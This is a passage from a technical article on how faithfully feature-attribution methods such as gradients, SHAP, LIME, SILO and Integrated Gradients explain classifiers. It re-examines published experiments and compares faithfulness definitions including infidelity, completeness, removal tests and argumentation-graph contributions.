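where mᵢ is the mean of feature i among the references and b is a constant. Adding feature i to the set always changes v(S) by wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), whatever the order, so the SHAP score is

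wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ).

Another version of SHAP replaces the missing features with values that are typical given the known ones. If the features are independent, this version gives the same formula.

Suppose the average income is 1.5 and the average debt is 1. For the loan classifier's log-odds, 2x₁ − x₂, this formula gives the applicant at (1, 1) a score of 2 × (1 − 1.5) = −1 for income and 0 for debt. SHAP correctly attributes the applicant's lower-than-average log-odds to a low income. But the gradient of the log-odds is (2, −1), so paying off some debt would raise them, and the debt score of 0 doesn't predict this.

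SHAP scores can't equal the gradient in general because a change of units affects them differently. SHAP's *Explaining a model that uses standardized features* notes that transforming a single feature doesn't affect the Shapley values. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars therefore shrinks its gradient but not its SHAP score. Dividing the linear model's SHAP score by xᵢ − mᵢ gives the gradient, wᵢ.

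Garreau and von Luxburg point out that Kernel SHAP, a popular way to estimate SHAP scores, solves a least-squares problem very close to LIME's, but with different weights and no bins. Both methods can therefore look like "local linear approximations", although neither necessarily approximates the classifier's slope at x.

### The 2022 experiments

Potyka and colleagues compared gradient scoring with LIME, SHAP and SILO on three public datasets with continuous features. One has 1,372 banknotes, genuine or forged, described by four measurements of their images. Another has 569 breast masses with 30 measurements of their cell nuclei, and the third has 768 women, some with diabetes, described by eight health indicators.

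SILO trains a random forest and uses it to decide which training points count as neighbours of the input. It then fits a linear model to those points, weighted by similarity, and uses the coefficients as scores.

The researchers trained a logistic regression and a simple neural network (a multilayer perceptron with five hidden layers of eight neurons each) on each dataset. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 76% on the diabetes data and was at least 95% on the other two datasets.

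For logistic regression, the researchers measured how well each method's ranking of the features agreed with the ranking of the classifier's weights. For the perceptrons, which have no single weight per feature, they compared each method's ranking with the gradient's. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones, and averaged it over the test data.

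| Dataset | Classifier | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | Logistic regression | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast masses | Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |
| Diabetes | Perceptron | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.256 |
| Banknotes | Perceptron | 0.837 | 0.640 | 0.260 |
| Breast masses | Perceptron | 0.938 | 0.293 | 0.297 |

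The gradient's correlation was 1.000 throughout, because each partial derivative in logistic regression is the corresponding weight multiplied by the same positive number, and for the perceptrons the gradient was compared with itself.

The gradient was also by far the fastest to compute. The next table gives the running times in milliseconds on a laptop.

| Dataset | Classifier | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
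|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 8.68 | 14.54 | 594 |
| Banknotes | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 30.99 | 13.30 | 183 |
| Breast masses | Logistic regression | 0.02 | 18.74 | 14.10 | 3,034 |
| Diabetes | Perceptron | 0.24 | 9.60 | 13.10 | 603 |
| Banknotes | Perceptron | 0.32 | 33.33 | 13.31 | 178 |
| Breast masses | Perceptron | 0.28 | 18.46 | 14.28 | 3,168 |

Potyka and colleagues estimated the gradient for the perceptrons with central finite differences. This took longer than the formula for logistic regression but was still at least 30 times faster than LIME. Even SHAP's three seconds would rarely matter for a single loan decision, though they could for millions.

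They conclude that LIME and SILO do reasonably well but that SHAP "does not seem to capture the true behaviour of the classifier at all", though the results support only a narrower conclusion.

### Correct rankings with incorrect sizes

Rank correlation measures only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 or adding 1,000 to each would not change the correlation, although the new scores could not predict a change in output. Logistic regression makes the test even easier because its features have the same order at every input. A method could ignore the input, return the weights every time and get a perfect correlation. Potyka and colleagues never measured the error e(h), so their experiments don't directly test local quantitative faithfulness.

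They do publish some individual scores, which reveal more. These are the results for the first banknote in the test data:

| Image feature | Weight | Gradient | SILO | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | −10.240 | −0.536 | −0.748 | −0.270 | −0.443 |
| Skewness | −7.508 | −0.393 | −0.571 | −0.212 | −0.014 |
| Curtosis | −7.001 | −0.366 | −0.530 | −0.167 | −0.042 |
| Entropy | 0.284 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

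SILO and LIME both rank the features correctly, but SILO's scores are about 40% to 45% too large, and LIME's seem to be about half the right size.

LIME's scores are hard to compare with the gradient because the researchers didn't report how they scaled the features or whether they used LIME's bins, though the results suggest answers to both questions. With bins, the sign of a LIME score would depend on whether the input is high or low in that feature. That would make the reported average correlations near 1 almost impossible, so the researchers almost certainly turned the bins off.

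The diabetes results suggest that each feature was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the first patient, LIME's score divided by the gradient is 0.16 for glucose, 0.12 for body mass index and 0.20 for age. These ratios match each feature's standard deviation divided by its range in the public dataset, as we would expect if LIME's scores were rates per standard deviation and the gradients were rates per full range.

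The difference in units also explains an apparent mistake in LIME's ranking. Potyka and colleagues observe that LIME ranks age, family history of diabetes and number of pregnancies incorrectly for this patient. LIME's scores are 0.041, 0.033 and 0.051, while the gradient's are 0.205, 0.238 and 0.256. Dividing LIME's scores by the features' standard deviations gives about 0.21, 0.23 and 0.26, which are in the same order as the gradient's values and almost equal to them.

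For the banknote, the same conversion gives LIME scores of about −1.32, −0.97, −0.90 and 0.03. The three large scores are each 2.46 times the corresponding component of the gradient. The earlier calculation predicts this common factor, because LIME averages the slope over a wide region and the classifier is much flatter at this banknote than in most of that region.

We need the classifier's output, C, to see the effect on predictions. The gradient divided by the weight is 0.0523, and for logistic regression this ratio equals C(1 − C), so C is either 0.055 or 0.945. SHAP's scores add up to C minus the average reference output, which is −0.496 here. If C were 0.945, the average reference output would be 1.44, which is impossible for a probability, so C must be about 0.055.

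| Change in the variance feature | Actual change in output | Gradient's prediction | LIME's prediction, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 | 0.0132 |
| −0.2 | 0.257 | 0.107 | 0.263 |
| +0.2 | −0.048 | −0.107 | −0.263 |

For a small change, the gradient is accurate and LIME is badly wrong, as the definition implies. When the feature falls by 0.2, about one standard deviation, LIME's prediction is far better than the gradient's, but when it rises by 0.2, LIME's is far worse. So we can't tell from LIME's failure to satisfy the definition which method is more useful for large changes.

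SILO's poor results on the breast data probably come from correlated features instead. The radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus are closely related, so the training data contain few examples where one changes without the others. A linear model fitted to such data can put a large positive coefficient on one feature and a negative coefficient on another with little effect on its accuracy. For the first patient, SILO gave the worst perimeter a score of 0.884 and the worst radius a score of −0.583, although the classifier's weights for both are positive. LIME avoids this problem because it varies the features independently. SILO's scores may still predict the effect of realistic joint changes well, but the experiments didn't test this.

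### SHAP's low correlations were predictable

For a linear model, SHAP gives each feature the score wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the feature's average, so the scores should not correlate much with the weights. If an input is reflected through the average, each above-average feature becomes below average by the same amount, and vice versa. Every score then changes sign, which reverses the ranking of the features and the sign of the scores' correlation with the weights. If the data are symmetric around the average, each input is as likely as its mirror image, so the correlations average exactly zero.

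Logistic regression isn't linear in the probability and the real data aren't symmetric, so the formula predicts low correlations but not exactly zero. The observed values, from −0.073 to 0.272, fit this. Potyka and colleagues tried other settings for SHAP and saw no improvement, but even exact SHAP scores would have done badly on this test.

Integrated Gradients would have had the same problem, although Potyka and colleagues describe it as a variant of gradient scoring. For a logistic regression, its score for feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average slope of the logistic function along the straight line from the reference input x′ to the input x. That average slope is the same positive number for every feature, so when the reference is the average input, the ranking is the same as under SHAP's linear formula.

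Potyka and colleagues also say it is unclear what SHAP scores mean for continuous features, because Shapley values come from a discrete setting. This objection is weak for linear models, where the formula has a clear meaning. SHAP considers subsets of features, so eight features give 256 subsets whether or not their values are continuous. Sampling is necessary when there are many features or many possible references. It adds noise, but noise isn't the main reason for the low correlations.

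The experiment is still a useful warning, because people may read a positive SHAP score as advice to raise or lower a feature. For the first diabetes patient, SHAP gave body mass index a score of −0.006, although a higher index always raises this classifier's predicted risk. This shows that SHAP scores aren't rates of change, though they may still correctly divide up the difference between an output and its reference.

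### The perceptron results

The perceptron results are harder to interpret because the gradient was the standard of comparison. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective ground truth and that a low correlation is difficult to interpret. A high correlation shows only that a method ranks features like the gradient, not that the gradient is the better explanation.

The perceptrons probably weren't differentiable everywhere either. Potyka and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings except for the number and size of the layers and the number of training iterations. The default activation is ReLU, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.neural_network.MLPClassifier*, and ReLU has a kink at zero. Few inputs lie exactly on a kink in the network's output, so the kinks matter little for the comparison, but they may help to explain why LIME agreed less with the gradient for the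 perceptrons than for logistic regression. LIME's samples cover many regions in which the network has different slopes, while the gradient comes from only one of them.

### What normalising the scores hides

Newer comparisons can also miss errors in the size of the scores. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares methods including Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME, but first takes the absolute value of every score and divides by the total, so that each method's scores add up to 1 whatever their original size.

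Normalising the scores removes their signs and overall size. For the loan applicant, the gradient (0.393, −0.197) becomes (0.67, 0.33). SmoothGrad's scores become exactly the same pair, and so do those from Integrated Gradients with the reference (0, 0), although these are about 18% too large as rates. Normalised scores can show whether methods divide importance between features in similar proportions, but not whether the original scores predict changes in output.

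A direct test would convert the scores to rates and use both their signs and sizes. For LIME without bins, this means dividing each score by the feature's standard deviation. For Integrated Gradients or SHAP with a single reference, it means dividing by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value, where that difference isn't zero. The test would then measure e(h) at several step sizes, using the same perturbations for every method. Results at the smallest steps would show which methods satisfy the definition, and results at larger steps would show which method is most accurate for the changes users care about.

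## How does the definition differ from other accounts of faithfulness?

Local quantitative faithfulness measures how well scores predict the effects of vanishingly small changes. Other accounts of faithfulness are based on larger changes, the sum of the scores, or the effects of removing features. Different accounts can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and for some classifiers no set of scores satisfies two of them at once.

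### Infidelity

The account closest to the 2022 definition is infidelity. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

E[(I·s(x) − (C(x) − C(x − I)))²],

where I is a random vector that the tester subtracts from the input, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of I. If we write h = −I, the quantity inside the square is the approximation error e(h). Infidelity is therefore the mean squared error of the scores' predictions, and lower is better. Yeh and colleagues have "significant" perturbations in mind, such as the whole difference between the input and a reference, or that difference for a random subset of the features.

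For a given distribution, a least-squares fit gives the scores with the lowest infidelity:

s* = M⁻¹ E[I (C(x) − C(x − I))].

M is the matrix whose entry for features i and j is the average of IᵢIⱼ. It has an inverse unless some nonzero vector is orthogonal to all the perturbations.

Suppose the perturbation for the loan applicant at (1, 1) raises or lowers either income or debt by a step t, with the four cases equally likely. Each of the best scores is then a central finite difference. With a step of 1 the best scores are (0.342, −0.190), and with a step of 0.1 they equal the gradient, (0.393, −0.197), to three decimals. At a step of 1, SmoothGrad's scores from the previous section, (0.347, −0.174), have a lower infidelity than the gradient. This fits Yeh and colleagues' general finding that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can reduce its infidelity.

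Making the perturbations smaller is not enough to make infidelity a test for the gradient. The next table compares the gradient with the wrong scores (0.5, −0.197).

| Step t | Infidelity, gradient | Infidelity, wrong scores | Divided by t², gradient | Divided by t², wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 × 10^−6 | 5.9 × 10^−5 | 0.00017 | 0.0059 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10^−10 | 5.7 × 10^−7 | 0.0000018 | 0.0057 |
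| 0.001 | 1.8 × 10^−14 | 5.7 × 10^−9 | 0.00000002 | 0.0057 |

Infidelity tends to 0 for both sets of scores as the step t shrinks, as it does for any scores when the classifier is continuous. Even an income score of 100 has an infidelity of 0.005 at a step of 0.001. Dividing infidelity by t² separates the correct scores from the wrong ones, just as dividing e(h) by ‖h‖ does in the definition.

To see why, take any distribution of perturbations I of limited size and shrink them all by a factor t. For a differentiable classifier with gradient g, the error of the scores s is −t I·(g − s) plus a remainder that vanishes faster than t. Squaring, averaging and dividing by t² therefore gives the limit

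E[(I·(g − s))²].

This limit is 0 only if I·(g − s) is 0 for almost every perturbation. If M is invertible, meaning the perturbations cover all directions, then s must equal g.

Yeh and colleagues derive the gradient differently in Proposition 2.3. They find the best scores for perturbations of size ε along one feature, then let ε tend to 0. Finding the best scores before taking the limit avoids the triviality, because at each positive ε some scores are better than others. But perturbing a single feature i determines only that feature's score, so the proposition holds for the whole gradient only if i ranges over all the features.

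Even after division by t², infidelity is slightly weaker than the definition, because it averages the error over perturbations while the definition limits the worst error. The earlier function x³y/(x⁴ + y²) has no faithful scores at the origin, since the error along the curve y = x² is about half the size of the perturbation. But if we draw directions at random and shrink the step size t, the mean squared error of the scores (0, 0), divided by t², tends to 0, because the perturbations with large errors lie in an ever narrower range of directions. The two tests agree for differentiable classifiers.

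### One framework, many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods each fit a linear model to the classifier. The methods differ in which inputs they use for the fit and in whether the linear model has to match the classifier's outputs or its gradients.

| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the linear model matches |
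|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus normal noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | x plus normal noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | x multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | x with some features set to zero | Outputs |

The eighth method multiplies the gradient by the input, and is the limit of Integrated Gradients as the random number approaches 1.

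Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits the classifier in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst loss is at least d. This follows because, by the definition of d, every linear model has a loss of at least d at some input, so its worst loss is at least d in any neighbourhood containing that input. For example, the gradient's linear model of the anomaly detector σ(x²) at x = −0.5 predicts 0.19 at x = 1, where the true output is 0.73.

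This theorem is compatible with the proof that only the gradient satisfies the 2022 definition. Han and colleagues themselves note that a best explanation exists once the neighbourhood is specified. Potyka and colleagues avoid choosing a neighbourhood by letting it shrink to the input, but as a result their definition guarantees nothing at any particular distance.

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by testing whether they exactly recover a classifier that is itself a linear model. The gradient passes this test because the gradient of a linear model is its vector of weights. SmoothGrad and C-LIME also pass, so the test doesn't distinguish between these three methods. It is a useful minimum requirement, but it doesn't determine how to explain a nonlinear classifier.

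### Completeness

Completeness requires the scores to add up to C(x) − C(x′), where x′ is a reference input. This can conflict with local quantitative faithfulness. For the one-feature classifier C(x) = σ(x), with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the outputs are 0.881 and 0.5, so completeness requires a score of 0.381. Local quantitative faithfulness requires the score to equal the gradient at x = 2, which is 0.105, so no method can meet both requirements for this classifier. Multiplying the gradient by the change of 2 in the feature gives 0.210, which doesn't satisfy completeness either.

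Yeh and colleagues show that if the only perturbation is the full difference x − x′, scores have zero infidelity exactly when multiplying each score by its feature's change gives contributions that satisfy completeness. Completeness therefore requires a correct prediction for only one change, which may be large.

Integrated Gradients scores depend on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), the scores are (½, ½), while with (1, 0) they are (0, 1). Both pairs add up to 1, which is the difference between the function's values at the input and at the reference. The gradient is (1, 1) whatever the reference, and its entries add up to 2. If both features fall by 0.1, the function falls by 0.19. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.2, but either pair of Integrated Gradients scores, read as rates, predicts only 0.1.

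### What complete scores can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the output changes when that feature varies within a distance δ of x. They consider complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

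Three simple classifiers show the problem. Each has one feature, and the reference is x′ = 0.

| Classifier | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Complete score at 1 | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.2x | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 + 0.6x − 0.4x² | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.676 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 − 0.6x + 0.4x² | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.724 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A complete score depends on the classifier's output at the reference, which need not be related to the slope at x. For example, 0.5 + 0.2x and 0.5 + 0.6x − 0.4x² both have a complete score of 0.2 at x = 1, but a small increase in x raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. The classifier 0.9 − 0.6x + 0.4x² has the same slope at x = 1 as 0.5 + 0.2x, but its complete score is −0.2.

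Bilodeau and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 generalises this example. A user might apply a rule to the scores to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling. The rule has a lowest probability of being correct over all models with the first behaviour, and another over all models with the second. Under the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, whatever the rule. Tossing a coin achieves that total, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

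The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around x, and some of the reference inputs must lie more than δ from x. Second, the possible models must include functions that have either of the two behaviours within δ of x and are piecewise linear beyond it. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption if the local behaviours are also piecewise linear. The proof uses models that depend on only one feature, so by completeness and linearity, that feature's score must equal the output at x minus the average output over the references. Changing the model far from x can therefore give the feature any score without changing the model's behaviour near x.

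The failure also occurs outside the worst case. For the function ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and two equally likely references, 0.87 and −0.87, the complete score and the slope have different signs about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for functions of this kind, but their condition on the references is too weak to guarantee it. A single reference of 0.8 meets the condition, yet the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The range does hold if the references average zero.

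The impossibility theorem covers only attribution methods that are both complete and linear, so it doesn't apply to the gradient, which isn't complete. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues go further and state that the gradient can perfectly distinguish features with small local effects from those with large ones. Under their Proposition 3.5, for every ε there is a distance δ for which the gradient is always enough to determine whether the output changes by at most δε/2 or by more than δε within that distance. As written, this is false if the model may be any differentiable function. The proposition fixes δ before the model is chosen, and a tiny ripple of the kind that Günther and colleagues use can make a model's gradient steep at x while its output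 barely changes over the distance δ.

The proposition becomes true if the gradient's rate of change is at most β. With δ = ε/(2β), the quadratic error bound implies that the partial derivative is at most 3ε/4 in size for every model with a small effect, and more than 3ε/4 for every model with a large one. Complete scores can still be misleading under the same limit, as they are for all three classifiers in the table, which have β of at most 0.8.

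Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the scores predicted which direction gave the higher average output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The gradient's advantage for very small changes therefore doesn't reliably extend to changes of this size. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs instead, which is better when the user knows which changes matter and can query the model.

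### Removing features

Other tests of faithfulness remove features and measure the effect on the output. Shanklin and colleagues describe two that are common for text. Both start with a selected set of features, such as those with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the tester removes the selected features, and sufficiency is how much it falls when the tester removes all the others. The scores count as more faithful when the first fall is large and the second is small.

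Correct rates of change can fail both the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. Suppose the average income is 1, the average debt is 3, and the tester removes a feature by replacing it with its average. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the gradient gives income the larger score, so the tester selects income. Replacing income changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping income and replacing debt lowers the output from 0.731 to 0.269, so sufficiency is 0.462. Selecting debt would give the best possible results, with comprehensiveness of 0.462 and sufficiency of 0. Debt explains why this applicant does better than someone with average values, but a small change in income has twice the effect of an equal change in debt.

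Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each favour a different explanation of the same output. Their example has four features that are either on or off, and infidelity tests the effect of switching off one feature at a time. These are the results, rescaled so that the output is a probability:

| Scores | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
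|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| (0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| (0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15) | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The scores with zero infidelity exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but they do worst on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both tests use only the two highest-scoring features and remove two at a time, so interactions between features affect the results. Local quantitative faithfulness can't distinguish between the scores in this case, because on-off features can't change by small amounts and any scores would satisfy the definition.

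Unlike the 2022 definition, removal tests apply to words and categories. Their main weakness is that removal can create inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as a sentence with half its words missing. The result may then reflect how the model handles strange inputs rather than which features it used for the original input.

### Networks of arguments

The same conflict between small changes, totals and removals arises in argumentation graphs, which are networks of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has an initial strength between 0 and 1, and a rule combines the influences on it into a final strength. The scores explain the final strength of one argument, called the topic.

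Kampik and colleagues adapted local quantitative faithfulness to such graphs in 2024. If an argument's initial strength changes by ε, the topic's final strength must change by ε times the argument's contribution score, with an error that goes to zero faster than ε. The printed formula sets the initial strength to ε, but the surrounding text makes clear that it should change by ε. Unlike the 2022 definition, this principle varies only one argument at a time, so it doesn't by itself guarantee correct predictions when several initial strengths change together.

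One of their examples has three arguments, each with an initial strength of 0.5. Argument c supports b, and b attacks the topic a. Under a rule called DF-QuAD, the support raises b to 0.75, and b's attack lowers a to 0.125. The example compares four measures of b's contribution to a:

| Measure | Calculation | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Remove b: 0.125 − 0.5 | −0.375 |
| Intrinsic removal | Cut off c's support, then remove b: 0.25 − 0.5 | −0.25 |
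| Shapley value | Average effect of b with and without c | −0.3125 |
| Gradient | Rate of change with b's initial strength | −0.25 |

The gradient and intrinsic removal agree here only by coincidence. If c had an initial strength of 0.8, intrinsic removal would still give −0.25, but the gradient would be −0.1. This is because b would already be stronger, so raising b's initial strength would have less effect.

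In the original graph, raising b's initial strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers a by 0.025, exactly as the gradient predicts. Lowering b's initial strength to 0 raises a by 0.125, also as predicted, but removing b raises a by 0.375. Removal has a larger effect because c can still strengthen b when b starts at 0.

Kampik and colleagues test the four measures under five rules for combining strengths:

| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
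|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the topic's strength changes, some argument has a nonzero score | Two rules | Two rules | All five | Two rules |
| The scores add up to the topic's total change | None | None | All five | None |
| An argument with no path to the topic gets a score of 0 | All five | All five | All five | All five |
| The scores correctly predict small changes | None | None | None | All five |
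| The score equals the effect of removing the argument | All five | None | None | None |

The gradient can miss a large combined effect. If two arguments of strength 1 attack the topic under DF-QuAD, either is enough to reduce the topic's strength to 0. Slightly weakening one doesn't change the topic's strength while the other remains at full strength, so both gradient scores are 0.

The claim that the gradient correctly predicts small changes under all five rules needs an exception, because three of the rules have kinks. Suppose a topic with an initial strength of 0.8 has one supporter and one attacker, both of strength 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the two cancel out. Strengthening the supporter by a small amount t raises the topic's final strength by 0.2t, but weakening it by t lowers the topic's final strength by 0.8t. No single score predicts both changes, so the principle can hold only where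 the final strength is differentiable.

Later work extends the measures to sets of arguments and to comparisons. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which removing either of two arguments strengthens the topic but removing both weakens it. The paper's gradient measure for a set is the largest gradient among its members, which identifies the single argument that would raise the topic most if strengthened. It isn't meant to predict joint changes, and the paper's tables of principles include no version of local faithfulness. In the graph with a, b and c, the largest gradient for the set {b, c} is −0.25. If the initial strengths of b and c both rise by 0.1, a falls by 0.045. Adding the two gradients predicts a fall of 0.05, while the largest gradient alone predicts 0.025.

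In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) explain why one topic is stronger than another by subtracting an argument's contribution to one from its contribution to the other. They prove that, of the removal, Shapley and gradient versions, only the gradient version always gives the correct direction for small changes in the gap between the topics. Their property concerns only direction, but a quantitative version follows because, if the errors for both topics vanish faster than ε, so does the error for the gap.

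To train a neural network with a racial bias, Yin and colleagues took records of 5,278 criminal defendants and changed the risk labels of many African-American defendants to a higher category. For one African-American defendant whom the network rated as medium risk, race had the smallest gradient score of eight features, −0.0175. When they explained why the rating was medium instead of low, race had the largest score, 0.2764. Across 141 defendants, this change improved the average rank of race from 5.16 to 2.62.

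This comparison illustrates well why it matters which output one explains, but it is less convincing as a test because the researchers chose the 141 defendants whose rating fell from medium to low when only their recorded race changed. Race is also a category in these data, so the gradient describes small changes in race that no record could contain. Changing the recorded race and running the network again shows the bias more directly.

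### One definition or several?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these disagreements arise because the general demand for faithfulness is incomplete. A test must also specify how to read the explanation, which inputs to compare with x, and how to combine the results. They reconstruct eight existing tests in these terms. Local quantitative faithfulness isn't among them, but it fits the same scheme fairly well.

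| Test | Reading of the explanation | Comparisons | Combining the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Scores predict changes in output | Perturbations from a chosen distribution | Mean squared error |
| Comprehensiveness | The output depends on the selected features | The input without those features | A single difference |
| Sufficiency | The selected features support the output | The input with only those features | A single difference |
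| Local quantitative faithfulness | Scores predict changes in output | All perturbations, as their size shrinks to zero | Limit of the largest error per unit of change |

The 2022 definition doesn't fit their framework exactly. Their framework measures how faithful one explanation is over a fixed set of comparisons, while the definition determines whether a whole method is faithful, using an endless series of ever smaller sets.

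Shanklin and colleagues see the eight tests as different ways of completing one shared concept, since all of them check an explanation against the model's outputs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their framework admits only tests of this kind. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would disagree about the concept itself. Their stronger argument is that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and we can't judge whether scores are accurate until we know how they are meant to be interpreted.

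The best argument for a single definition is that it limits discretion. Infidelity requires choosing a distribution, completeness a reference, and removal tests a way to remove features. A company may choose whichever options make its explanations look best. The 2022 definition requires none of these choices, and it allows only one set of scores for a differentiable classifier whose features can vary freely.

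The argument for choosing a definition of faithfulness by its purpose is that the gradient may not answer the user's question. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default among the applicant's features, then reports the features with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice must explain why the applicant fell short of it. The gradient doesn't use a reference or a threshold, so it can't by itself explain why the bank refused the loan.

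They also give an example in which Shapley values are a poor guide for the applicant. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice listing the two highest-scoring reasons would include missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed problem.

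The gradient can do better here. If each problem is measured from 0 to 1 and the log-odds include the term 4x₁x₂ for the interacting pair, the gradient at (1, 1, 1, 1) is (4, 4, 3, 2.5), which ranks credit history and credit use highest. But if either problem alone is enough to add 4, the term becomes 4(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂). The gradient then gives both a score of 0, because slightly reducing one has no effect while the other remains at 1. The notice would omit the largest reason for the refusal, even though the scores would correctly predict every small change.

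Potyka, Yin and Toni, who proposed the 2022 definition, now treat it as one option among several. In their 2026 work with Antonio Rago, they recommend the removal measure for asking what would happen without an argument, the gradient for measuring sensitivity to small changes, and Shapley values for dividing up a whole difference. This is sensible, and it doesn't have to give companies more discretion if a regulator specifies the question and the test before anyone computes the scores.
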